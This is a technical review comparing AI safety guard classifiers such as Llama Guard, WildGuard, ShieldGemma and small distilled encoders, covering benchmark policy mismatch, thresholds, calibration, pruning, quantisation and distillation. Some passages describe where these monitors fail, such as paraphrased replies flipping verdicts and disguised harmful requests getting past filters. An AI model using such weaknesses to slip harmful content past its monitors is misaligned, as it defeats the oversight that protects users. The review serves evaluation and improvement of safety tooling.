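A guard can do well on this benchmark by agreeing with a toxicity scorer. On the RealToxicityPrompts items alone, the 270M EthicalEye has the third-highest F1, ahead of WildGuard and Granite Guardian. Llama Guard 4 catches 92% of the HarmBench prompts and 93% of the StrongREJECT prompts but only 22% of the harmful RealToxicityPrompts items. By type of harm, it catches 81% of the violent items and 12% of the profane ones. Meta's default hazard categories don't include profanity, which makes many of these misses correct verdicts under Meta's policy.

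Another test casts further doubt on the result for gpt-oss-safeguard. *PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training guards from written policies, reports that the 20B version had an average F1 of 0.81 on seven sets of replies, 0.01 below WildGuard's. Its F1 on BeaverTails was 0.80, which requires a recall of at least 0.67 even if precision is perfect. Harsh and colleagues report a recall of 0.36 on their BeaverTails items. Harsh and colleagues used a subset of the harm categories and wrote their own policy instructions for the guard. Either choice could have lowered the score, as could leaving out the replies.

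Llama Guard 4 also does poorly in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, where its average F1 is 0.759 on English prompts and 0.675 on English replies, compared with 0.794 and 0.707 for the older Llama Guard 3 8B. The older model scores higher on 13 of the 14 test sets. This is not evidence that extra parameters reduce accuracy, because Meta made Llama Guard 4 by pruning a different and much larger model, and it has to classify images as well as text.

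### Content policy

The gap between the strict labels of Aegis and the permissive ones of OpenAI Moderation can also reorder guards from different makers. In the precision-recall plots of the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, WildGuard fits Aegis well but flags too much on OpenAI Moderation. The F1 scores in the same report show how far this can change a ranking:

| Guard | Aegis prompts | OpenAI Moderation |
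| --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.894 | 0.721 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.715 | 0.795 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.703 | 0.821 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.678 | 0.735 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.690 | 0.805 |

The smallest guard leads by 18 points on Aegis, where F1 mostly falls as size rises, but comes last on OpenAI Moderation. Neither order has much to do with parameter count. Averaging over many test sets doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on the mix of strict and permissive sets.

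*Safety-Flag* (2026) compares four guards from different makers on the same items and labels, each in its native format. Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flags 5% of the safe items and misses 35% of the harmful ones. ShieldGemma 9B wrongly flags 4% and misses 50%. The two 7B guards flag more readily. WildGuard wrongly flags 13% and misses 11%, and NVIDIA's Aegis guard wrongly flags 19% and misses 17%.

ShieldGemma looks for four types of harm (sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment), so a test with a wider definition of harm will count some verdicts that are correct under ShieldGemma's own definition as misses. A high threshold would also produce few false alarms and many misses, so these error rates alone are not enough to separate the two causes.

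### Training data

Two guards built on the same model give the clearest evidence that training data can matter more than size. Fatehkia and colleagues took the chat model from which Google made ShieldGemma 2B and trained it on about 90,000 examples of their own and 50,000 from public safety datasets. Across their seven sets of replies, the new guard averages an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for ShieldGemma 2B. A version trained on the public examples alone averages 0.81. Different training therefore raised the average by 14 to 16 points, while the larger ShieldGemma 9B, at 0.66, did no better than the 2B model.

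Part of the gain comes from training on data similar to the tests. Most of the 50,000 public examples are from the training portion of BeaverTails. The seven test sets include BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, which share a source. On Aegis 2.0, which contributed no training examples, the new guard and ShieldGemma 2B tie at 0.81. But on GuardEval, which also contributed none, the new guard leads by 0.76 to 0.63. The two teams also used different output layers and training settings, so data may not account for the whole difference.

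A guard's accuracy also depends on which chatbots wrote the replies in its training data. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested guards on replies from ten chatbots under attack. The stricter of NVIDIA's two Aegis guards had an F1 of 0.31 on replies from Llama 2 and 0.89 on replies from Zephyr. NVIDIA had trained it on replies from Mistral, which Zephyr is based on. WildGuard, which was trained on replies from a wider range of chatbots, stayed between 0.80 and 0.95. The chatbots differ in how many of their replies are harmful, which by itself changes F1, but WildGuard's narrower range on the same replies suggests that varied training data helps.

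### Thresholds

Guards from different makers also assign probabilities on different scales, so a single threshold of 0.5 can favour one over another. Fatehkia and colleagues found that ShieldGemma's F1 on the training portions of their datasets was highest at a threshold of 0.14 for the 2B version and 0.17 for the 9B version. They used these thresholds for the averages of 0.67 and 0.66 above. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, F1 for both ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaks at a similarly low threshold of around 0.1.

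Some of the distance from 0.5 comes from F1 itself. F1 can also be written as 2TP / (items flagged + items harmful). Suppose that a guard flags one more item, which has a probability p of being harmful. On average this adds 2p to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, which raises F1 only if

p > F1 / 2

The threshold that maximises F1 is therefore half the F1 it achieves, provided the probabilities are accurate. For a guard with an F1 of 0.67, that threshold would be about 0.33. ShieldGemma's best thresholds are about half that, so its probabilities are too low for the labels in these datasets.

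Using 0.5 anyway can greatly reduce accuracy. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) used 0.5 as the boundary between safe and unsafe on BeaverTails, and found that ShieldGemma classified 48.0% of the replies correctly at 2B and 47.7% at 9B. If 57% of the replies are harmful, as in the sample that Rao and colleagues used, flagging all of them would give an accuracy of 57%. With the lower thresholds, Fatehkia and colleagues obtained F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.75 on BeaverTails, only slightly better than the 0.73 that flagging everything would give. A better threshold therefore removes the worst of the problem but does not make ShieldGemma a strong guard on this set.

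Pinneri and Louizos tested two sizes of guard from each of three makers. In all three families, the two sizes were less than four points apart in accuracy. Granite Guardian, for example, scored 79.9% at 2B and 80.8% at 8B. At either size, it was more than 30 points ahead of ShieldGemma.

### Calibration

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among verdicts with 90% confidence, for example, nine in ten should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights the gaps by the number of verdicts:

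ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If a guard is 95% confident in every verdict and right 80% of the time, its ECE is 0.15.

In their calibration study, Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 datasets. On prompts, WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.144, and the first Llama Guard had the highest, at 0.285. On replies, the averages ranged from 0.114 for MD-Judge to 0.280 for the 13B HarmBench classifier. Several guards, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, gave most of their verdicts on one common test set with more than 90% confidence. A high F1 did not guarantee reliable confidence, as WildGuard had an F1 of 0.93 but an ECE of 0.35 on a set of adversarial prompts.

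Policy mismatch also affects expected calibration error (ECE). WildGuard's ECE is 0.05 on the XSTest prompts and 0.12 on Aegis, but 0.34 on OpenAI Moderation, the set on which it flags too much. If a guard is confident that a borderline text is harmful but annotators with a looser policy labeled it harmless, ECE counts the disagreement as overconfidence.

Guards also lean towards one verdict even when a prompt has no content. When Liu and colleagues submitted a single space as the prompt, WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5% and the first Llama Guard gave it 75.5%. The stricter Aegis guard gave it 29.4%, so at a threshold of 0.5 it would flag a blank message. Contextual calibration, which divides out this lean, slightly lowered average ECE on prompts for the other five guards but raised WildGuard's from 0.144 to 0.241. Temperature scaling, which divides both token scores by a constant,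 helped more on replies. It doesn't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, so it can improve a guard's calibration but can't correct a guard that flags too much or too little.

Evidence on whether calibration improves with size is thin. The 13B HarmBench classifier had a higher ECE on replies than its 7B counterpart (0.280 against 0.178), but the two started from different base models. ShieldGemma's best thresholds suggest that its 2B and 9B versions underestimate harm by similar amounts. In a related test, Pinneri and Louizos rephrased replies without changing the meaning and checked whether the verdict changed. Among replies that ShieldGemma had first marked unsafe with at least 75% confidence, at least one rephrasing reversed the verdict on 53% at 2B and 39% at 9B. For Granite Guardian, the share rose from 36% at 2B to 60% at 8B.

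The training method may matter more than size. *Safety Reconstructed* presents LLaDA-Guard, an 8B guard that hides words in a text and tries to restore them twice, once with the label "safe" and once with the label "unsafe". It chooses the label that makes the original words more probable. LLaDA-Guard has a lower expected calibration error (0.088) than Qwen3Guard (0.138). The paper attributes this to LLaDA-Guard having to account for the whole text, whereas an ordinary guard learns only to predict one verdict token.

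Guards that reason before they answer are especially hard to compare with others. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) finds that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores are at zero or one, probably because the written reasoning has already determined the answer. This leaves almost no room to adjust the threshold. With the false positive rate capped at 1%, the guard keeps only about a tenth of its recall. A non-reasoning guard in the same paper had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.043, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.015.

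### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

In a fair comparison, people would label every item under one written content policy. Each source would supply both safe and harmful items, so that a guard could not score well by recognising a text's source. WildGuard cannot take the policy as input, so the main result should cover only the types of harm included in every guard's training. No item should appear in any guard's training data. Makers don't always publish enough to check this, but newly written items would mostly avoid the problem.

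The testers would then use a separate sample to set each guard's threshold so that all the guards have the same false positive rate, such as 5%, and compare recall on the test items. With 1,000 harmful items and a recall near 80%, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points either way. If a reasoning guard has only one usable setting, the testers could adjust the other guards to match its false positive rate. Each guard should run in the format its makers trained it on, with any reasoning switched on, and the results should include its running time.

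Even then, a difference between one maker's 4B guard and another's 12B guard would reflect everything the two makers did differently. To measure the effect of size, the testers would need guards from each maker that differ only in size.

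## Shrinking Llama Guard 3 from 8B to 1B

Meta's Llama Guard 3 has three text versions, with file sizes of 14.9 GB for the 8B guard, 2.8 GB for the 1B guard, and 0.4 GB for a compressed 1B guard, which is small enough for a phone. On Meta's own English test, going from 8B to 1B lowers F1 from 0.939 to 0.899 and raises the false positive rate from 4.0% to 9.0%. Compressing the 1B guard does not appear to reduce accuracy further on this test, with an F1 of 0.904 and a false positive rate of 8.4%, but on public test data the compressed guard does clearly worse than the uncompressed one.

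*LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) explains how Meta made the compressed guard. Meta built both small guards from Llama 3.2 1B, a general-purpose language model, rather than by cutting down the 8B guard. It used the 8B guard only as a teacher for the compressed one. Comparing the 8B and 1B guards therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size, because their base models differ in other ways too.

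### From 2.8 GB to 0.4 GB

| Step | File size afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B with 16-bit weights | 2.8 GB |
| Remove 4 of 16 blocks and narrow the rest | 2.1 GB |
| Store the weights of the linear layers in 4 bits | 0.9 GB |
| Store the input vocabulary table in 4 bits | 0.5 GB |
| Cut the output layer to 20 tokens | 0.4 GB |

Llama 3.2 1B has about 1.2 billion parameters. It uses the same embedding table to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, but the phone software Meta chose can't use one table for both, so the model needs two copies. This brings it to 1.5 billion parameters, 35% of which are in the two tables.

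The first cut removes whole blocks. A language model of this kind is a stack of blocks, and each block takes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and adds an update to it. If the update is small, the output vector points in nearly the same direction as the input vector, and the model may work almost as well without the block. Meta's engineers measured this with the average cosine similarity between the two vectors:

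similarity = E[ (x_in · x_out) / (‖x_in‖ × ‖x_out‖) ]

For example, a block that turns (10, 0) into (10, 1) has a similarity of 0.995, while one that turns it into (10, 10) has a similarity of 0.71. The engineers averaged this similarity over a few thousand batches of training data and reduced the model from 16 blocks to 12.

Fedorov and colleagues reverse the pruning criterion when they write that blocks with low similarity make small updates and can be removed. They took the measure from *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which defines a block's influence as 1 minus its average similarity and removes the blocks with the least influence, meaning those with the highest similarity. The mistake is probably only in the wording, since removing the most influential blocks would have damaged the model badly.

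Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of the parameters from four models of 7 or 13 billion parameters. Without retraining, the models kept 85% to 92% of their average score on 13 benchmarks. Llama 2 7B dropped only from 45.4 to 44.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but from 19.4 to 0.7 on a summarisation task. Guards choose from a short list of answers, as in the exam, so they may tolerate this kind of cut better than chatbots do.

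Smaller models seem to have fewer blocks to spare. In *FoldGPT* (2024), similarity stayed above 0.8 across several consecutive blocks in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B, but across only two in TinyLlama, a 1.1B model. Cosine similarity may also be a poor guide to which blocks matter. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares similarity rankings with the performance lost when a layer is removed, across three models and ten tasks, and finds that similarity was wrong about a layer's relevance in 93.8% of cases. Meta fine-tuned its guard after pruning, which can repair some of the damage from a bad choice. But Fedorov and colleagues tried no other way of choosing blocks, so it isn't known whether a different four would have been better.

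The second cut narrows the blocks that remain. Each block contains a feed-forward network with 8,192 internal units, or neurons. The engineers scored each neuron k by its mean squared activation:

importance of neuron k = E[ h_k² ]

A neuron whose output h_k is usually near zero adds little to the block's result. Each block keeps 6,400 neurons. Together, the two cuts reduce the model to 1.12 billion parameters and remove nearly 40% of the parameters outside the vocabulary tables.

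Most of the saving in file size comes from quantisation, which stores each number less precisely. In the linear layers, which hold most of the model's weights, each weight becomes one of 16 whole numbers between −8 and 7. Every group of 256 weights has its own scale s:

s = max|w| / 7.5

stored number = round(w / s), limited to the range −8 to 7

If the largest weight in a group is 0.15, then s is 0.02. Dividing a weight of 0.033 by s gives 1.65, which rounds to 2, and the guard later converts this back to 0.04.

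Across hundreds of millions of weights, such errors could noticeably change the verdicts. The engineers therefore applied the rounding during fine-tuning too, so that the weights could adapt to it. A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, which leaves training no slope to follow. The training procedure therefore uses the rounded weights to compute the guard's answer but ignores the rounding when calculating how to adjust the weights. The guard also rounds the inputs to each linear layer to 8 bits, with a new scale for every token.

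The input vocabulary table, by then 23% of the parameters, was easier to shrink. The engineers rounded its values to 4 bits without retraining, and accuracy hardly changed.

Meta's last step, which is specific to guards, was to shrink the output layer from 262.6 million parameters to 40,960. Llama 3 models score about 128,000 tokens each time they produce one, but Llama Guard 3 needs only 20: "safe", "unsafe", the numbers 1 to 14 for hazard categories, and four tokens for formatting. Each token's score comes from its own row of the layer, so deleting the other rows doesn't change the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" or the harm probability computed from them. The input table can't shrink this way because users may type any word.

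Meta's comparison lists the compressed guard at 1.1 billion parameters, its size before this last step. The version that runs on phones has about 0.86 billion. On a Motorola phone, it produced its first token within 2.5 seconds and then at least 30 tokens per second. A verdict is a few tokens long, so nearly all of the wait is for the first token.

### Distillation from the 8B guard

To recover accuracy lost in compression, Meta trained the small guard to reproduce the 8B guard's probabilities as well as its verdicts. In the notation of Fedorov and colleagues, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

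E[ L(y_s, y_t) ]

where y_s and y_t are the student's and the teacher's token scores, and L is the cross-entropy between them. After converting the scores to probabilities, the loss for one token position is

L = −Σ p_teacher(v) × log p_student(v)

with the sum running over the tokens v in the vocabulary.

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the student on the label alone, so if the label is "unsafe", the loss keeps falling as the student's probability for "unsafe" approaches 1. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives "unsafe" 0.7 and "safe" 0.3, a student that matches it has a cross-entropy loss of 0.61, and a student that gives "unsafe" 0.99 has a loss of 1.39. The student therefore learns which items are borderline, but it also learns the teacher's mistakes and content policy.

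Distillation raised F1 on Meta's internal test data by 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Fedorov and colleagues don't say whether this figure is for English or for all languages, and they report no repeat runs. They name Llama Guard 2 8B as the teacher in their introduction, but Llama Guard 3 8B in the section on distillation. Llama Guard 3 8B is more likely, because Meta's model card also names it.

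The gain from distillation probably explains why the compressed guard looks as good as the ordinary 1B guard, since Meta describes distillation only for the compressed version. If the 1.3 points apply to English, the compressed guard would have scored about 0.891 without distillation, a little under a point below the ordinary guard's 0.899. Distillation would then have more than made up for the loss from compression. An uncompressed 1B guard trained with the same teacher might have scored higher than both, but Meta reports no such test.

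### Accuracy on Meta's test

The table gives English results on Meta's internal test and the public XSTest set. The XSTest results are in the model card but not in the paper. GPT-4 had Meta's hazard list in its instructions but had not been trained as a safety classifier.

| Model | Internal F1 | Internal false positive rate | XSTest F1 | XSTest false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
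| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.939 | 0.040 | 0.884 | 0.044 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.899 | 0.090 | 0.821 | 0.068 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, compressed | 0.904 | 0.084 | 0.737 | 0.152 |
| GPT-4 | 0.805 | 0.152 | 0.895 | 0.128 |

On the internal test, shrinking the guard from 8B to 1B lowers F1 by only four points but more than doubles false alarms. It's less clear whether the 1B guard also misses more harm, because Meta publishes neither recall nor the share of harmful items. The F1 formula gives some limits. Recall can't exceed 1, so at least 29% of the test items must be harmful. If the share is below about 36%, the 1B guard catches more harm than the 8B guard, and its lower F1 comes entirely from false alarms. If half the items are harmful, recall falls from 0.92 to 0.89.

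Either way, the 1B guard's extra false alarms would far outnumber its extra misses in ordinary traffic. If 100 of 10,000 messages were harmful, then using the recall figures for an even split, the 8B guard would flag 92 harmful messages and 396 safe ones. The 1B guard would flag 89 harmful messages and 891 safe ones, so fewer than one in ten of its flags would be right.

The internal test also favors Meta's guards because it follows the same hazard list they were trained on, which comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Meta notes that any guard tends to do better on data that matches its own policy. The results for GPT-4 suggest that the advantage is large, since GPT-4 trails the 8B guard by 13 points on the internal test but leads it by one point on XSTest.

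Fedorov and colleagues claim in their introduction that the compressed guard beats the 1B guard on both F1 and false positive rate in five of eight non-English languages. But in their results, its F1 is higher in three of the languages, equal in one and lower in four, and its false positive rate isn't lower in any of the eight. Later in the paper they claim only that its F1 is "on par or higher" in five, which is true if a 0.4-point deficit in German counts as on par.

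### Tests on public data

The apparent parity between the two small guards disappears on XSTest. The original set has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and the published rates fit those numbers exactly. They imply these counts:

| Guard | Safe prompts wrongly flagged (of 250) | Unsafe prompts missed (of 200) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 11 | 33 |
| 1B | 17 | 49 |
| 1B, compressed | 38 | 61 |

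Compression more than doubles the false alarms, from 17 to 38, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. The step from 8B to 1B looks different here than on the internal test. Most of the loss comes from missed harmful content, and the six additional false alarms could easily be due to chance.

The compressed guard's performance may have dropped because Meta used its training data both to measure which blocks and neurons mattered and to fine-tune the model afterwards to repair the damage. If the internal test resembles that data, it would reflect the repair but not any loss on unusual inputs. XSTest consists of deliberately unusual inputs, such as harmless questions with violent wording. But it is small and specialised, and Meta published no results for the compressed guard on ordinary public data such as ToxicChat.

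IBM's tests of the two uncompressed guards are the best evidence of how shrinking from 8B to 1B affects accuracy. Padhi and colleagues ran both on public data and found an AUC of 0.826 for the 8B guard and 0.796 for the 1B guard. When each guard's threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of safe items, the 8B guard caught 64.8% of harmful items and the 1B guard caught 54.6%. This ten-point loss of recall is a more useful figure for an operator than the four-point loss of F1. The comparison also avoids the main problems with Meta's figures, since the data are public and the false positive rates are equal, and IBM had no obvious reason to favour one Meta guard over the other.

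In a later benchmark, by contrast, the 1B guard scored higher than the 8B guard, but the 1B result is almost certainly an artefact. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the multilingual guard PolyGuard, collected safety rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law and cybersecurity. Language models then wrote texts that break the rules and similar texts that comply with them. Across the eight fields, the 1B guard had an average F1 of 0.485 and the 8B guard 0.423. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that scale alone doesn't make a better guard.

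Half of the Poly-Guard items are unsafe, so a coin toss would score an F1 of 0.50, higher than either guard. The 1B guard's recall is between 44% and 53% in every field, and its F1 implies a similar false positive rate. In cybersecurity, it flags 53% of the unsafe items and about 52% of the safe ones, so its verdicts are essentially unrelated to whether an item is safe. The same guard did far better than chance in Meta's and IBM's tests, so the most likely explanation is a fault in the Poly-Guard test's set-up, such as the wrong input format.

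The 8B guard's results vary much more between fields. It catches 70% of the unsafe cybersecurity items and wrongly flags about 1% of the safe ones. In law, it seems to flag safe items more often than unsafe ones. Kang and colleagues had a model rewrite the malicious legal requests to sound beneficial, which may have made them look more innocent than the safe requests. The 8B guard's average is lower than the 1B guard's partly because it flags very little in some fields, which on a balanced set gives a lower F1 than random guessing would.

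### Hazards that depend on facts

Meta recommends the 8B guard where possible because it may classify more accurately, although it costs more to run. Meta also warns that judging some hazards, such as defamation, intellectual property and elections, requires up-to-date factual knowledge.

Under the model card's definitions, a reply counts as defamation only if it is "verifiably false" and likely to injure a living person's reputation. The elections category covers incorrect information about when, where or how to vote. A guard can often recognise a threat from its wording, but it can't tell from the wording alone whether a voting date is false.

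Smaller models generally hold less factual knowledge, so the 1B guards are probably weaker on these hazards. Meta doesn't publish scores by hazard, so the size of the loss is unknown. A larger guard would only partly solve the problem, because its training data also has a cutoff and wouldn't show that a polling place moved last week. Meta advises using more complex systems for applications that are highly sensitive to these hazards.

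## Teaching harm judgment to classifiers below half a billion parameters

In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers of several sizes on WildGuard's data, which comes closest to the size ablation that WildGuard's developers never ran. A guard with 435 million parameters can match the 7B WildGuard on WildGuard's own test set, but its F1 is two to three points lower on data from other sources. With 71 million parameters, F1 is about five points lower than WildGuard's on that test set and twelve points lower elsewhere.

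### WildGuard's training data

Rao and colleagues released WildGuard's training set along with the classifier in June 2024. The set has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with replies.

Most of the prompts are synthetic. GPT-4 wrote harmful requests covering 13 types of harm, and harmless requests that look harmful, such as one for Captain Ahab's social security number. The team then disguised many requests of both kinds with tricks that real users had tried on chatbots. These adversarial items make up nearly half of the total and split almost evenly between harmful and harmless, so a guard can't do well in training by treating every disguise as a sign of harm.

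Several chatbots wrote candidate replies, some under instructions to comply and some under instructions to refuse. GPT-4 then labelled the results for WildGuard's three tasks (harmful prompt, harmful reply and refusal), so WildGuard is partly a distillation of GPT-4. Rao and colleagues had human annotators check 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators' majority on 92% of the prompt labels and 95% of the refusal labels, but on only 82% of the labels for harmful replies.

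The rest of the set is 9,491 prompts that annotators wrote by hand for earlier datasets and 1,888 requests from real users, labeled by OpenAI's moderation service. Even a 7B guard depends heavily on training examples that resemble the text it will classify. The real requests make up only 2% of the data, but without them WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat fell from 0.708 to 0.605. Removing the synthetic adversarial items lowered its F1 on the adversarial prompts in WildGuardTest from 0.855 to 0.771.

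Rao and colleagues trained a 7B Mistral model for two passes over this data, in about five hours on four data-centre GPUs. Training on all three tasks together helped most with detecting harmful replies, where average F1 on public test sets was 0.824, compared with 0.764 for a guard trained on that task alone. On detecting refusals, WildGuard scores 0.886 on its own test, close to GPT-4's 0.924 and far above the 0.731 of the best earlier open classifier.

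As a filter around a 7B chatbot, WildGuard cut the success rate of disguised harmful requests from 79.8% to 2.4%, and the chatbot refused only 0.4% of harmless ones. These results are close to a best case because the team produced the test requests with the same method as the adversarial training data.

### A loss with two targets

Lee and colleagues replaced the 7B Mistral model with DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with 435 million parameters. They trained it on WildGuard's data with Llama Guard 3 8B as the teacher. Their loss for each item is

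loss = (1 − λ) × KL(p ‖ q) + λ × cross-entropy(c, q)

where p is the teacher's harm probability, q is the student's, and c is the dataset's label, 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

It is zero when the student gives exactly the teacher's probability. The second term penalises the student for giving a low probability to the correct label:

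cross-entropy(c, q) = −c log q − (1 − c) log(1 − q)

The paper omits this term's minus signs, surely by mistake, since training on the printed version would push the student away from the labels. Lee and colleagues weight the two terms equally by setting λ to 0.5.

In their experiments, average AUPRC was highest when they first rounded the teacher's probability to 0 or 1. This is the opposite of Meta's approach with its compressed 1B guard, which learned to match the teacher's probabilities. With a rounded verdict t in place of p, the divergence becomes an ordinary cross-entropy too, and the whole loss reduces to a single cross-entropy with the target

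(t + c) / 2

The target is 1 when the teacher's prediction and the label are both "harmful", 0 when both are "safe", and one half when they disagree. In that last case, the loss is lowest if the student assigns equal probability to the two classes.

Lee and colleagues thought that WildGuard's harmful requests were too similar to one another for a small model to learn from them alone, so they had a language model write 100,000 more. Each request went into the training set three times, once with a refusal, once with a harmful reply and once with no reply. These items have only the teacher's labels, so the student can learn only the teacher's verdict from them.

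### How the 435M student compares with WildGuard

The table gives F1 scores from *HarmAug*. The first two sets contain only prompts, and the last two test response classification. The scores for the 435M student are averages over three training runs.

| Test set | WildGuard 7B | Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 435M student | 435M student, with synthetic requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.727 | 0.806 | 0.709 | 0.724 |
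| ToxicChat | 0.655 | 0.486 | 0.612 | 0.628 |
| HarmBench replies | 0.860 | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.833 |
| WildGuardTest replies | 0.750 | 0.685 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| Average | 0.748 | 0.708 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

When trained without the synthetic requests, the student is two points behind WildGuard on average. It ties WildGuard on WildGuardTest, whose items come from the same process as the training data, and trails by an average of 2.7 points on the other three sets. The gap is widest on ToxicChat, at 4.3 points, about three times the standard deviation across the student's training runs. Rao and colleagues report a higher ToxicChat score for WildGuard (0.708) than Lee and colleagues do, probably because the two teams used different versions of the set. Lee and colleagues tested both the student and WildGuard on the same version.

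These gaps don't come from size alone. WildGuard and the student also differ in architecture, and only the student had Llama Guard 3 as a teacher. Lee and colleagues don't report a student trained on the labels alone, so it isn't clear whether the teacher helped or hurt.

The synthetic requests raise average AUPRC from 0.796 to 0.836 but average F1 by less than a point. AUPRC rises nine points on OpenAI Moderation and seven on ToxicChat, barely changes on HarmBench, and falls slightly on WildGuardTest. The student therefore ranks unfamiliar prompts much better, although its classifications at a threshold of 0.5 barely improve. With a better threshold, the improved ranking might also raise F1.

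It is less clear that more varied requests cause the gain. When Lee and colleagues removed the copies without a reply, average AUPRC fell to 0.763, lower than with no synthetic data. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training the classifier on prompts without replies.

The result in the table also comes from the best of six language models that Lee and colleagues used to write the requests. The other five gave an average AUPRC of 0.819, while swapping, inserting and deleting words in the existing training data gave 0.816. Synthetic requests therefore typically add closer to two points than four, and the much simpler word edits achieve most of that gain.

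### How a student can beat its teacher

The 435M student has a higher average F1 than its teacher (0.736 against 0.708) and a higher average AUPRC (0.836 against 0.772). The student learned from WildGuard's labels as well as from the teacher, which makes this result less surprising.

Suppose that the labels mark every request of some type as harmful, while the teacher flags only 40% of them. If the student can't tell which ones the teacher flags, its loss is lowest when it gives them all the average target:

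(1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7

This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the student flags every one of them, including the 60% that the teacher misses.

The scores on individual test sets fit this explanation. The student beats its teacher by seven points on WildGuardTest and 14 on ToxicChat. WildGuard's data helps directly with both, since one of its two sources of real requests comes from LMSYS, the organisation whose chatbot demo supplied ToxicChat. The teacher leads on the two sets with no such link, by eight points on OpenAI Moderation and two on HarmBench.

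The student's lead in AUPRC comes entirely from ToxicChat. On the other three sets, the student averages 0.863 and the teacher 0.867. A second set of results in the same paper gives slightly different scores for the teacher, including an F1 of 0.700 instead of 0.685 on WildGuardTest, but the pattern is the same. The student is a better guard than its teacher only for the kinds of text that WildGuard's data covers.

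### From 435 million parameters to 71 million

Lee and colleagues also trained three smaller versions of DeBERTa with the same data and synthetic requests. The last two columns give the difference in F1 points from WildGuard 7B, first on WildGuardTest and then averaged over the other three sets.

| Student | Average F1 | Average AUPRC | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
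| 71M | 0.644 | 0.759 | −4.8 | −12.2 |
| 142M | 0.678 | 0.795 | −5.3 | −7.5 |
| 184M | 0.709 | 0.809 | −1.4 | −4.7 |
| 435M | 0.736 | 0.836 | +0.7 | −1.9 |

Size matters far more at this scale than for larger guards. Average F1 rises by nine points from 71M to 435M, while Qwen3Guard gains less than two points from 0.6B to 8B. The smallest students are even smaller than their nominal sizes, which include the vocabulary table. In the 71M student, this table takes up 49 million parameters, leaving only 22 million to process the text. The 435M student has 304 million parameters for processing.

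F1 rises by about 3.4 points per doubling of the parameters that process text between the 71M and 142M students, and by about 1.5 points per doubling between the 184M and 435M students. The gains from added size are therefore already shrinking below half a billion parameters, which agrees with the small gains other developers found above that size. Training runs of the same student differ by less than a point in average F1, so chance doesn't explain the differences between sizes.

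The large loss on unfamiliar data comes mainly from ToxicChat, where F1 falls 19.6 points, from 0.628 at 435M parameters to 0.432 at 71M. F1 falls by only 7.6 points on OpenAI Moderation, 3.8 on HarmBench and 5.5 on WildGuardTest. ToxicChat's small share of harmful prompts magnifies its drop in F1, but its AUPRC also falls by 13 points, more than on any other set, so the smallest student really is worse at telling harmful requests from safe ones.

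### Encoders and decoders

Most guards are decoders, which generate text from left to right and represent each token using only that token and the ones before it. In "How do I kill a Python process?", a decoder's representation of "kill" can't draw on "Python process". The decoder can still work out the meaning by the end of the sentence, but an encoder can use the words on both sides from the start. Encoders can't write explanations, but that doesn't matter if the only output is a label.

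Lee and colleagues compared four base models of roughly similar size on the same training data:

| Base model | Type | Parameters | Average F1 | Average AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | encoder | 335M | 0.686 | 0.784 |
| RoBERTa-large | encoder | 355M | 0.704 | 0.816 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | encoder | 435M | 0.736 | 0.836 |
| Qwen2 chat model | decoder | 494M | 0.691 | 0.706 |

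The decoder is the largest model but has the lowest AUPRC, below even the 71M DeBERTa. But its F1 falls between those of the 142M and 184M students. The choice of encoder also matters, since the three encoders differ by five points in both F1 and AUPRC despite having almost the same number of parameters outside their vocabulary tables. The 125M RoBERTa does as well as BERT-large.

One weak result doesn't show that decoders of this size make poor guards. Lee and colleagues tested a single decoder and don't report adjusting its training settings. The 0.6B Qwen3Guard is also a decoder and does nearly as well as the 8B version in English, but it had over a million training examples. A small decoder may need more data than WildGuard provides.

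### GLiGuard

Fastino Labs also trained its encoder, GLiGuard, on WildGuard's data, which allows a second comparison with WildGuard. *GLiGuard* (May 2026) gives the model's size as 0.3B parameters. It doesn't explain why this is larger than its starting point, DeBERTa-v3-base, which Lee and colleagues count at 184 million.

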